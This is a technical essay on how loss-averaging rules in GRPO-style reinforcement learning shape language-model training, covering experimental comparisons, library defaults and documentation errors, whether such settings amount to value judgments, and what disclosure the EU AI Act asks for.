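Noise should mainly slow training, because it averages out over many updates, and a batch four times as large halves it. Bias could limit the final result of even a long run, because sampling more responses doesn't change it. In the fitted curve, noise should lower $B$ and bias should lower $A$.

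The long runs fit this only in part. Sequence averaging has a bias in direction, but it reached the same ceiling as prompt averaging, within the error margin. It also has less noise, but the run that used it was not more efficient. Batch size may be part of the reason. Khatri and colleagues used 768 responses per update and He and colleagues used 320, so there was less noise to remove. An experiment that varied both batch size and the averaging rule could test this.

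### Learning the preference during training

Another approach is to leave the preference for long or short responses open and adjust it as the model trains. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, start from token averaging and multiply the token losses of each response by a factor $f_i$:

$$f_i=G\,\frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}},\qquad g_i=\Big(1+\eta\,\frac{T_i-\bar T}{\sigma_T}\Big)^{\lambda}$$

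In this formula, $g_i$ is an ordinary number, not a gradient. $\bar T$ and $\sigma_T$ are the mean and standard deviation of the response lengths in the group, and $\eta$ is a fixed scale, set to 1/9 in the paper. If $\lambda$ is 0, all the factors equal 1 and the rule is token averaging. A negative $\lambda$ gives more weight to shorter responses, and a positive $\lambda$ gives more weight to longer ones. Training starts $\lambda$ at 0 and updates it along with the model's parameters.

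The factors stay close to 1 unless $\lambda$ is large in magnitude. In the four-response example, a $\lambda$ of −1 makes a token in the shortest response count 1.3 times as much as a token in the longest. Sequence averaging makes it count twelve times as much, and $\lambda$ would have to fall to about −9 to match that.

Training moves $\lambda$ in whichever direction raises the objective. Before the first update on a batch, every token's term equals the advantage of its response, so the objective rises when weight moves from wrong answers to correct ones. If the correct answers are shorter, $\lambda$ falls, whether or not this helps the model learn. This seems more mechanical than letting the model decide its own token preference, which is how Wang and colleagues describe it. The method could still be useful, because it offsets the extra weight that token averaging gives to long wrong answers.

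They trained three Qwen2.5 base models for 160 steps on 8,523 mathematics problems, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The table shows average accuracy over eight test sets:

| Model size | Sequence averaging | Token averaging, batch | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.9% | 36.5% | 37.8% |
| 3B | 42.8% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| 7B | 51.8% | 51.9% | 53.5% |

λ-GRPO beats the better of the two fixed rules by 1.0 to 1.6 points. AMC alone supplies between 30% and 40% of its gain over token averaging at each size. The gain is consistent across sizes, but it comes from short runs with one family of models. Response length hardly changed. On the 3-billion-parameter model, all three rules settled between 660 and 700 tokens.

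### Where the findings conflict

The fixed-rule results in that table give little support to the advice in *Part I* to use token averaging with base models. If base models generally did better with it, token averaging should have won clearly at all three sizes, but the two rules finished within 0.6 points of each other. On Countdown, He and colleagues found sequence averaging ahead with models from the same Qwen2.5 family. Huang and colleagues also found that the ranking changed with the model, but not simply according to whether it was a base model.

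Variation in response length explains more of the pattern. Nohara and colleagues saw sequence averaging do badly on a base model that produced short attempts and a few very long ones. In the *λ-GRPO* runs, the average response had nearly 700 tokens and the limit was 2,048, so no response could be much more than three times the average. A limit this low can hide an effect that would appear if responses could be longer.

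How the rules compare also depends on the task. Using the same models and code for both tasks, He and colleagues found that the older rules had a stable order on Countdown but not on mathematics. When they raised the smaller model's length limit from 3,072 tokens to 8,192, the lead of sequence averaging over token averaging grew from 1.1 points to 3.3 on Countdown but shrank from 0.4 to 0.2 on mathematics. With one run per setting, these changes are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that a higher limit matters on tasks where models tend to write overlong responses.

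Statistical noise can explain most of the small gaps. A half-point difference on mathematics means little when repeated runs can differ by one or two points. But noise does not plausibly explain the 22-point drop on AIME that Wang and colleagues found in *ARLArena* when they used sequence averaging to train a base model to use tools. The averaging rule can have a large effect when response lengths vary widely, and the direction of that effect depends on why some responses are long.

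This is also why two projects can start from the same arithmetic and choose opposite rules. Kassenaar and colleagues chose token averaging to protect the long responses their model gives to the hardest problems. *EviRover* (2026), which trains an agent to search and inspect repeatedly, rejects token averaging because failed attempts and redundant steps also make a record longer, so a few long records can dominate the update. In the four-response example, token averaging concentrates the weight about as much as if the update relied on 2.4 equally weighted responses.

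The evidence from agents does not show which of them is right. Token averaging did better on four of the five tasks in *ARLArena*, but that study averaged within single turns, while the argument in *EviRover* is about whole trajectories.

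## In what sense is an averaging rule a value judgment?

An averaging rule is variously described in the literature as a bug, an engineering setting and a preference. Whether projects that choose opposite rules disagree about values depends on which description is right.

### A bug, a setting or a preference

Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by response length is a calculation error. They start from the gradient of a stated goal, expected reward, and conclude that response length and the standard deviation of rewards "should not appear in the RL objective". On this view, there is no point asking what values the division expresses.

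PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but all five open-source implementations they checked did. They suspect the mistake came from pretraining code, where programs pack text into blocks of fixed length, so dividing by the length means dividing by a constant. In reinforcement learning the lengths vary, so the same code has a different effect.

The argument holds only where the goal determines the choice. Expected reward is an average over prompts as well as responses, so it depends on how often each prompt appears in the training set, which somebody chose. It also does not distinguish between two models that earn the same reward. Liu and colleagues count the shorter wrong answers under Dr. GRPO as better "token efficiency". The reward did not measure tokens, so this standard comes from outside the stated goal, though most people would accept it.

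Khatri and colleagues treat the averaging rule as an engineering setting and judge it by how fast a model improves and how good it becomes. They chose how to scale advantages the same way, comparing dividing by the standard deviation within each prompt's group, dividing by the standard deviation over the whole batch, and not dividing at all. All three performed similarly, so they chose the batch version, which they considered theoretically sound and found marginally better. By this standard, an engineer has a good reason to keep a biased rule such as dividing by length if it reduces noise enough for a model to learn more from the same compute.

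Speed and accuracy are values too, in one sense of the word. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) annotated more than 3,500 sentences from 100 highly cited papers. They counted a property as a value if a paper presented it as desirable in machine learning research. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and efficiency in 84%, while none mentioned autonomy or justice, and 98% mentioned no possible negative effects. This definition is broad enough to include properties with no moral content. It shows that engineers rely on values when they choose a measure, but it doesn't show that the averaging rule adds another value.

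The case for calling an averaging rule a preference is that it affects trade-offs the reward leaves open. A right-or-wrong checker does not determine how to weigh brevity against thoroughness, or whether progress on hard prompts matters more than reliability on easy ones, but training still pushes the model in some direction on both questions. In the λ-GRPO paper, Wang and colleagues refer to the "implicit token preferences" of GRPO and its variants.

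Statisticians face a similar choice between averaging over individuals and averaging over groups. Suppose that 90% of the 900 pupils at a large school pass an exam, and 50% of the 100 pupils at a small one. The pass rate is 86% averaged over pupils and 70% averaged over schools. Both figures are correct, but an official who tries to raise the second is counting each pupil at the small school nine times as much as each pupil at the large one, which is a judgment about how much each pupil should count.

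The comparison has limits because tokens, unlike pupils, have no claim to fair treatment. Token weights matter only because they affect what the model learns to write. The comparison fits prompts better, since different kinds of prompts often come from people who want different things.

### Inductive risk

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) sets out a classic argument in the philosophy of science that technical decisions can require value judgments. No amount of evidence fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

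Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the argument to choices of method. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals, a strict threshold for statistical significance misses more real effects, and a lax one produces more false alarms. For a given experiment, scientists can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Douglas observes that they usually take the threshold from the tradition of their field or from their statistical software. Developers do much the same when they use the default averaging rule in a training program.

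The parallel is closest when the reward already treats some mistakes as worse than others. The reward in *Falcon Perception-HD* penalised missed objects more heavily than false ones, which is a judgment, in Rudner's sense, about how serious each kind of error is. An averaging rule that favours shorter lists would push the model towards missing objects without changing either penalty. The parallel is weaker for competition mathematics with a right-or-wrong checker, where all wrong answers are penalised equally and the stakes are closer to those in Rudner's belt-buckle example.

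Douglas discusses the philosopher Ernan McMullin's objection that the people who apply science, not the scientists, should weigh the consequences of error. A developer could similarly argue that whoever deploys a model can ask it for shorter answers. Douglas replies that scientists take many risks before they report a result, and that public decision-makers never learn about them. This applies to averaging rules too, because someone who downloads a finished model can measure how long its answers are but can't tell why they are that long. Asking for brevity may still undo some of the effect on length, but it is less likely to restore skills that training neglected because it gave some prompts little weight.

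### Intentions, triviality and the optimum

One objection is that nobody intended the preference. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, separates four ways a choice can be value-laden: values justify it, values motivate the person who makes it, someone's values influence it, or it helps or harms something of value. A developer who copies a line of code that divides by length isn't trying to encourage long wrong answers, so the choice is not value-laden in the second sense. It can still be value-laden in the fourth sense, because it can affect users.

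Ward considers a scientist who settles an arbitrary choice by flipping a coin. No value has to motivate the option that comes up, but it has the same consequences as if the scientist had chosen it deliberately. Ward adds that someone who flips a coin has given up on justifying the result. Inheriting a default is similar, and the lack of intent doesn't show that the default is harmless or defensible.

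Another objection is that this makes every choice of hyperparameter a value judgment, which leaves the term with no useful meaning. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, accepts that some senses of the term are trivial. Nearly all machine learning starts with a practical problem and ends with practical consequences, so nearly every design choice affects something of value. He therefore looks at engineers' reasons for their choices. He also thinks some philosophers conclude too quickly that if data cannot settle a choice, ethical or social values must. Engineers often have reasons that concern only how well an algorithm learns, and reducing noise is one of them. He concludes, though, that other values enter when engineers put those reasons into practice.

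The remaining objection is that the effects may vanish at the optimum, since Davis and Recht showed that different prompt weights share the same ideal solution. One way to assess this is Wilholt's (2025) argument, in *Degrees of Value-Ladenness and Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, that value-ladenness comes in degrees and that a choice is less value-laden when its effects are too small to matter for anyone's purposes.

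His examples come from statistics. The 5% significance level goes back to Ronald Fisher, who worked at an agricultural research institute, where repeating a field trial usually meant waiting a year. A much stricter standard would have left researchers with few results. The physicists who found the Higgs boson faced less of a trade-off between reliability and speed, because they had so much data that they could wait for a p-value of 0.0000003.

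A developer who trains with small batches may accept a biased averaging rule because it is less noisy. With very large batches, noise is already low, so there is less reason to accept the bias. Prompt weights also matter less as a model gets close to solving every prompt.

Length is different, because the optimum that Davis and Recht describe puts all the probability on correct answers but does not determine how to divide it among them. A model that always writes a correct 100-token solution gets the same perfect score as one that always writes a correct 400-token solution. Once every response is correct, training stops changing the model. The averaging rule affects the path a run takes to that point, and therefore which solution it ends up with, so a difference in length could remain even after training reaches a perfect score.

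### When a setting is value-laden

These objections suggest a narrower use of the term. A setting is value-laden if the stated goal does not settle it, it changes outputs in ways that users notice, and the reasons for choosing it involve weighing one good against another. The learning rate has large effects on outputs, but the goal settles it, because developers want the rate that trains best. The random seed can also change outputs, and no goal settles which seed to use, but nobody prefers a seed because it serves some users better than others.

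Length division meets the condition about noticeable outputs, at least for small base models, whose wrong answers can become much longer. It fits the other two conditions poorly. Maximising expected reward supports dividing by a constant, and the main reason to depart from that is to reduce noise, which is a matter of learning efficiency. Length division also favours both shorter correct answers, which could be defended as saving readers' time, and longer wrong answers, which serve no obvious good and can fairly be called a bug. It comes closer to a value judgment in tasks such as listing objects, where a shorter answer may be less complete.

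Token averaging is mostly an engineering setting when all the prompts are of one kind. Over a large batch it stays close to the gradient of expected reward, and most of the arguments about it concern stability. When a batch mixes tasks, however, those with the longest answers get most of the weight. If the tasks compete for the model's capacity, the choice of averaging rule could favour some users over others. Expected reward does not fully settle which rule to use, because it depends on the mix of prompts, which the developers also chose. Most published comparisons train on mathematics alone, so they can't show whether users of a model trained on several tasks would notice a difference.

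Deciding whether to use spread normalization involves weighing one good against another. Extra weight on hard prompts can help people who can check many attempts, but it may make results worse for people who read only one. Davis and Recht note that designers usually justify their choice of advantages as reducing variance, even though that choice also determines what training maximises. They expect the best transform to depend on the context.

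The evidence for noticeable effects is weaker. Khatri and colleagues saw little difference between kinds of normalization. Barakat and colleagues found a trade-off between single and repeated attempts, but it came from prompt weights much more uneven than GRPO's. GRPO's spread normalization is therefore the kind of choice that can be a value judgment, but in Wilholt's terms probably only to a low degree.

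### Would a length term in the reward be easier to inspect?

Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about the value judgments they make. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) similarly argues that people have to recognise values before they can choose them deliberately. For response length, the obvious way to choose deliberately is to put the preference in the reward.

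Suppose a correct answer of $T$ tokens earns a reward of $1-0.00025\,T$ and a wrong answer earns 0. A correct 100-token answer then earns 0.975 and a correct 400-token answer earns 0.9. The formula also determines how much accuracy extra reasoning must add to raise the average reward. A model that answers in 100 tokens and is right 80% of the time earns 0.78 on average. A method that takes 500 tokens earns more only if it is right more than about 89% of the time. Someone who thinks this requirement is too strict can argue for a smaller coefficient.

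Sequence averaging sets no such fixed trade-off between accuracy and length. With the baseline held at the success rate, it scores each response $(r-b)/T$. If the success rate on the prompt is 50%, the short method averages (0.8 − 0.5)/100, or 0.003. A 500-token method that is always right scores only 0.001, so training favours the short method however accurate the long one is. If the success rate is 80%, the short method averages 0, and any 500-token method that is right more often scores higher. The accuracy gain needed to offset 400 extra tokens thus falls from an impossible amount to zero as the model improves. A developer who wanted the same effect from the reward would have to write a formula that penalises wrong answers less the longer they are, and a colleague reading it would probably object.

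In the λ-GRPO runs, the preference for correct formatting is easy to read from the reward, which was 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. For a wrong answer, using the required format is therefore worth a quarter of the distance between the worst score and the best. The preference about length is harder to read because it depends on $\lambda$, whose value means little without the formula.

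But spread normalization can change how much a stated preference counts. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are wrong, but two have the right format. The rewards are −0.5, −0.5, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A group with two correct answers and two badly formatted wrong ones gets the same advantages, so the push towards good formatting in the first group is as strong as the push towards correctness in the second. Kassenaar and colleagues warned about the same problem with a tiny length penalty. Spread normalization would also distort the length penalty in the example with $1-0.00025\,T$.

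A length term is therefore easiest to inspect when the rest of the update preserves the proportions of the reward. Dividing the loss by a constant, without normalizing by the spread of the rewards, largely does this.

An explicit preference for brevity can still be a bad one. For example, length penalties made Nohara and colleagues' base model less accurate. A developer who sees accuracy fall can lower the penalty's coefficient and train again, whereas sequence averaging has no separate setting for brevity.

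## Are these choices documented?

These choices are only partly documented. Anyone can look up the averaging rule in the code of an open training library, but the manuals and papers that describe such code are less reliable. Several give a formula that differs from what the program computes, and one practitioner's guide describes the opposite of the rule's actual effect.

### Five programs that divided by length

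In March 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that five open-source projects all divided the PPO loss by response length. Three were general training libraries (TRL, OpenRLHF and verl), and two, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, were attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The PPO formula that Liu and colleagues use does not include this division. The mismatch predates GRPO, and they suspect that it came from pretraining code, where every block of text has the same length.

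The audit also weakens the evidence that reinforcement learning generally makes reasoning models' responses longer. Several teams had seen responses grow during training, as DeepSeek did, even though they used different algorithms. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO, which has no length bias as formulated. But their code divided the loss by response length anyway, so their results were not an independent check on whether the division contributed to the growth.

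The audit labels each program biased or unbiased and prints one typical piece of code, so it doesn't fully record how each program averaged its loss. Whether the programmers made a mistake depends partly on which PPO formula they meant to implement. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book gives a PPO loss that is divided by the number of tokens, and its sample PPO code averages within each response. A reader who learned PPO from that book would see nothing wrong with the five programs.

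### What the libraries do by default

*GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for the current version of Hugging Face's training library TRL, labels the original GRPO rule, sequence averaging, "not recommended due to length bias". The default option, "dapo", divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the update across all devices.

Around version 0.16.1, Hugging Face listed a different default, "bnpo", which divides by the number of tokens on each device separately. The company had added "dapo" by version 0.22.1 and had made it the default by version 1.6.0. "GRPO with TRL's default settings" in a paper could therefore mean either rule, depending on the version. Neither is the rule in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that the manual names as the source of the method.

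The table compares TRL with two other libraries. Swift is an open-source fine-tuning toolkit, documented in Swift's *Loss Types*. TorchRL is the PyTorch project's reinforcement learning library, and its options appear in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.grpo*.

| Library | Default | Name for sequence averaging | Guidance to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, around 0.16.1 | Token averaging on each device | "grpo" | Advises against sequence averaging; warns that the default varies with the batch on each device |
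| TRL 1.6.0 | Token averaging over the whole update | "grpo" | Advises against sequence averaging |
| Swift 4.1 | None given with the formulas | "grpo" | Gives formulas without recommending one |
| TorchRL 0.11 | Token averaging | "prompt_mean" | Notes that the default gives long sequences more weight |

Hugging Face adopted only part of what Liu and colleagues recommended. Both editions of the TRL manual warn that dividing by the standard deviation may bias training according to difficulty, but both list it as on by default. A user who wants the full Dr. GRPO method has to change two settings.

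Constant division in TRL depends on a third setting, the maximum response length, which serves as the constant and is 256 tokens by default. Raising that limit to 8,192 tokens makes each token's weight 32 times smaller, so a change meant only to allow longer answers also shrinks the gradient. An optimiser such as Adam would cancel much of this reduction.

TorchRL has a similar problem. Its averaging option applies to the main loss and the optional bonus for varied output, but not to the optional penalty for drifting from a reference model. The code averages that penalty over every position in the padded table of tokens, including positions that the mask has set to zero, so one very long response adds padding to all the others and weakens the penalty on each real token. The penalty is off by default, but a developer who turns it on gets two averaging rules, only one of which appears in the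 settings.

### Options that bundle two choices

In TRL and Swift, a single setting called `loss_type` selects both the averaging rule and the method for limiting large updates, so a user who wants to change one can change the other by accident.

SAPO, for example, replaces GRPO's abrupt clipping with a smooth reduction in weight. The formula in Hugging Face's manual divides each response's loss by its length, and according to Swift, SAPO averages the same way as GRPO. Someone who picks "sapo" for its smoother clipping therefore also gets an averaging rule that is discouraged in TRL under the name "grpo".

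CISPO limits the importance ratio but lets every token contribute to the gradient. Both libraries pair it with token averaging over the whole update. In ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues combined CISPO with prompt averaging instead, so selecting "cispo" in either library does not reproduce their recipe.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists five components of the DAPO method, but the option `loss_type="dapo"` switches on only one, the token-level loss. Three others need separate settings, and TRL does not support the fifth, which replaces prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. In the DAPO team's results on AIME 2024, that filtering added eight percentage points and token averaging added one. A paper that reports using DAPO on the basis of this option may therefore include the component with the smallest measured improvement and lack the one with the largest.

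### When the result depends on the hardware

Large training runs split each update across several devices. In the simplest setup, each device averages the loss over the tokens in its own responses, and the program then averages the devices' results. This equals a single average over all the tokens only if every device holds the same number of tokens.

The four-response example shows how much the split can matter. The two correct responses have 100 and 400 tokens, and the two wrong ones have 300 and 1,200. Every row in the table uses the same line of code, which averages over the tokens on each device:

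| Responses on each device | Weight of the 1,200-token response | Share of weight on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All four on one device | 0.60 | 75% |
| 100 and 300; 400 and 1,200 | 0.38 | 75% |
| 100 and 1,200; 300 and 400 | 0.46 | 68% |
| 100 and 400; 300 and 1,200 | 0.40 | 50% |
| One response on each device | 0.25 | 50% |

The last row is sequence averaging. When "bnpo" was the default, Hugging Face warned that with one response per device, the loss is the same as under the original GRPO rule. Long responses take up a lot of memory, so a developer who is short of it may have to train with one response per device. The developers who train on the longest responses are therefore the most likely to get the length bias they meant to avoid.

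By default, that version of TRL sampled eight responses per prompt and placed eight responses on each device. If all eight responses on a device belonged to the same prompt, averaging on each device and then across devices amounted to prompt averaging. The same option could therefore produce sequence averaging, prompt averaging or token averaging over the whole batch, depending on how many responses each device held and how the program distributed them.

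One published model report, *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025), mentions the problem. It describes a medical reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on multiple-choice questions. Adly, Samy and Fawzy note that they normalized the loss over the local batch only, "leading to slight variations depending on local batch size". The wording is close to the TRL manual's, which suggests that they used the "bnpo" option. "Slight" is a fair description if each device holds many responses, since the total response length will then be similar across devices, but not if each holds only one or two.

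The remedy adds little overhead. Each device shares its token count, then divides its loss by a total based on all the counts. TRL and Swift do this under the name "dapo". TorchRL describes its default as a "global" average, but the code averages only the tokens it receives, so the average is local to each device if a developer splits the update across devices and does nothing else.

Swift's instructions for getting DAPO's token-level loss have also changed. In version 3.8, they were to select "bnpo". The version 4.1 guide to *DAPO* offers "bnpo" or "dapo" as if they were interchangeable, although Swift's formulas give them different denominators. Two people who follow this guide on the same hardware can therefore end up with different losses.

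### Descriptions that contradict one another

Papers differ on whether the *DAPO* formula means prompt averaging or token averaging over the batch, and software manuals contain the same ambiguity. The formula in Hugging Face's manual divides by the number of tokens in one group, but the description of the option refers to the tokens in the whole accumulated batch. Adly and colleagues also print a formula for one group but say they normalized over the local batch.

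Hugging Face also describes the effect of the rule in two ways. In its list of options, it credits the DAPO paper with a rule "to eliminate length bias". Earlier on the same page, it credits Liu and colleagues with showing that DAPO's rule reduces the bias without eliminating it. The March 2025 version of their paper does not include *DAPO* in its references, so it is unlikely to contain that demonstration. The more cautious description fits the arithmetic better, because a token's weight still depends on how long the sampled responses are.

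The name "prompt_mean" in TorchRL is likely to mislead anyone who tries to reproduce ScaleRL. Khatri and colleagues use "prompt average" to mean prompt averaging, but TorchRL's "prompt_mean" performs sequence averaging, the rule that ScaleRL replaced.

Token averaging gives longer trajectories more weight, but in *ARLArena*, Wang and colleagues describe it as "invariant to trajectory length at the sequence level". *FlashREINFORCE* and *EviRover* contradict this description. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), which trains agents on one attempt per task, gives a trajectory's weight under token averaging as its length divided by the total length of all trajectories. If one trajectory has 500 tokens and another has 5,000, the longer one gets 91% of the weight. Wang and colleagues' description is correct only for single tokens, whose weight does not depend on which trajectory they belong to. They do point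 out that longer trajectories count for more under a related rule, which adds up the token losses of each trajectory.

GSPO adjusts its importance ratio for response length, which brings length division back into the gradient, as *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* found. Lambert's summary of algorithms instead describes this adjustment as preventing length bias. GRPO also divides by length. The code in the book shows this division, but the formula in the summary omits it, giving the loss as a sum over whole responses with no average over tokens.

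Small documentation errors can also make an original method harder to recover. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives a sample configuration for *DeepSeekMath*, with a comment that the paper does not specify its hyperparameters. The sample uses the settings from DeepSeek-R1 instead, including a reference penalty of 0.001. But *DeepSeekMath* does specify some of its hyperparameters, including a penalty of 0.04 and 64 responses per question. The sample does select the original averaging rule.

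### Two textbook explanations

The clearest error about direction is in a book for practitioners, Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026), which has a chapter on loss aggregation. The chapter begins with correct code for token averaging and sequence averaging, and rightly explains that under token averaging a long response influences the update more than a short one.

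Verma then wrongly blames token averaging for the weak penalty on long wrong answers, calling it "exactly the length bias that Dr. GRPO" was built to remove. The weak penalty comes from sequence averaging, which divides each response's loss by its length. For responses that keep growing while accuracy stays flat, Verma recommends sequence averaging in this chapter and Dr. GRPO in another. These remedies are opposites, because Dr. GRPO removed that division.

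The objective printed in *DeepSeekMath* divides by response length, and Liu and colleagues based their criticism on that formula. This contradicts Verma's further claim that no GRPO paper has a length bias in its objective and that the bias comes only from how programmers take the sum. The claim fits PPO better, since the audit found that PPO's code differs from its formula. Verma is still right that developers should read their training program to find out which rule it uses.

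Sequence averaging can be a good choice even if the explanation given for it is wrong. *FlashREINFORCE* also recommends it, but gives a reason that matches the arithmetic: token averaging gives longer failures extra weight. *EviRover* supports the same choice with a derivation in an appendix. A developer who accepts either argument knows what problem sequence averaging is meant to solve, but one who follows Verma would expect it to strengthen the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, when it weakens that penalty.

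Lambert avoids the error by working through an example. One response has 5 tokens and the other has 10. In each, the last token has a loss of 10 and the others have a loss of 1. Sequence averaging takes the average loss of each response, 2.8 and 1.9, and then the mean of those two, which is 2.35. Token averaging divides the total loss of 33 by all 15 tokens, which gives 2.2.

These two results are so close that it is hard to tell from the loss value alone which rule produced it. The token weights differ more. Under sequence averaging, the last token has a weight of 0.1 in the short response and 0.05 in the long one. Under token averaging, its weight is about 0.067 in both. Lambert correctly concludes that sequence averaging gives tokens in short responses larger gradients, and adds that the best choice depends on the training setup.

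Even this explanation has an error in its code. In the script that compares gradients, the line for token averaging leaves out the advantages, which are 2 for every token, so the script reports a gradient of 0.09 per token instead of 0.18. The error does not affect the comparison between short and long responses, but it would mislead a reader who compared gradient sizes across averaging rules.

### What developers disclose about their models

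Few reports disclose the loss-averaging rule, explain why the developer chose it, and also describe how it affected the model's behaviour.

In *Gazal-R1*, Adly and colleagues give the formula and explain that token averaging keeps longer responses from being penalised too lightly. They cite *DAPO* for the method but report no comparison of their own. They did test two settings of a separate penalty on long answers. With that penalty, average length fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245 before recovering to 465. That change is so large that readers can't tell whether the averaging rule itself made the explanations shorter or longer. This matters more for a medical model than for one that solves competition problems, because a doctor may rely on the explanation as well as the answer.

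*DAPO* also gave its formula and the reasons for it, and included curves for response length. Khatri and colleagues compared averaging rules only by pass rate. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing behaviour by measuring the length of wrong answers.

Khatri and colleagues also reviewed other developers' reports. They say the reports on Magistral, from the French company Mistral, and on Kimi k1.5 and MiniMax-01, from two Chinese companies, describe the training recipes but don't include extensive experiments to show why the chosen designs are better than the alternatives. A reader could repeat the training from such a description but couldn't tell how the model would have differed under another rule.

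Khatri and colleagues write that OpenAI released no details of how it trained its o1 models, which started the current wave of reasoning models. Outsiders cannot work out these details from the length of the finished model's answers, because too many other things affect that length.

A model's weights do not show how the developer averaged the losses during training either, and a developer can publish the weights while keeping the training code private. The training configuration is more useful than the weights for identifying the averaging method.

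### What European law asks for

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring this kind of documentation. Annex XI lists what providers of general-purpose AI models must record, as appropriate to the model's size and risk. The list includes the training methods, "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", "what the model is designed to optimise for" and, where applicable, the relevance of the different parameters.

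These words could cover loss aggregation. Dividing by response length changes the score that training maximises, and spread normalization changes how much each prompt counts towards it, so a full answer about what training optimises would mention both.

A less demanding reading is more likely in practice. The Act does not define a "key" design choice, so providers can decide which ones to describe. What a model is "designed" to optimise for also suggests an intended goal, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, and few developers intend their averaging rule to make wrong answers longer. A provider could plausibly satisfy the text by stating that it used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve reasoning.

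The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a model documentation form. Providers use it to give a general description of the main stages of training, covering the same items as Annex XI, and to explain how and why they made their key design choices. The form has no separate field for the loss function or the averaging rule, though a careful provider could still include them.

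Even complete answers might not reach the public, because providers prepare this documentation for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which can request it. The Act also exempts many models released under free and open-source licences from this duty, unless they pose systemic risk. The legal duty is therefore weakest for small open models, which make up most of the models in the published comparisons.

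### What adequate disclosure would contain

The details that matter fit in a short list:

- **The denominator.** The report should state what the program divides by, and whether it counts tokens over a response, a turn, a trajectory, a prompt's group or the whole update. If it counts them separately on each device, the report should give the number of responses per device.
- **The scaling of advantages.** This means whether the program divides by the standard deviation of rewards, and whether it computes that figure for each group or for the batch.
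- **The tokens and responses left out.** Programs may exclude text returned by tools, responses cut off at the length limit, or groups in which every response has the same reward. All of these exclusions change the weights.
- **The importance ratio and clipping.** A ratio for the whole response can bring division by length back in, as it does in GSPO.
- **The software version and settings.** A name such as "GRPO" or "DAPO" is not enough, because defaults change and libraries use the same name for different rules.
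- **The lengths of correct and wrong responses during training.** Without them, a reader who knows the rule still can't work out how it divided the weight.
- **Any alternatives tested, and what the developers measured.** If they tested none, one sentence can state that.

A few lines are enough to document most of these choices for a given run. An entry might read: "Token losses summed over each update of 768 responses and divided by the token count across all devices; advantages divided by each group's standard deviation; responses cut off at 16,000 tokens kept in the loss; no other rule tested." Explaining the reasons for the choices would take a little longer, but those reasons matter if an averaging rule can involve a value judgment.

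Training programs could supply much of this information automatically. TRL's trainer can already draft a model card, the summary page published with a model, and it has access to the settings it used. It also records the average, shortest and longest response lengths at each stage of training, and the share of responses that hit the length limit. Its standard metrics do not separate the lengths of correct and wrong responses, although the trainer has the lengths and rewards needed to do so.
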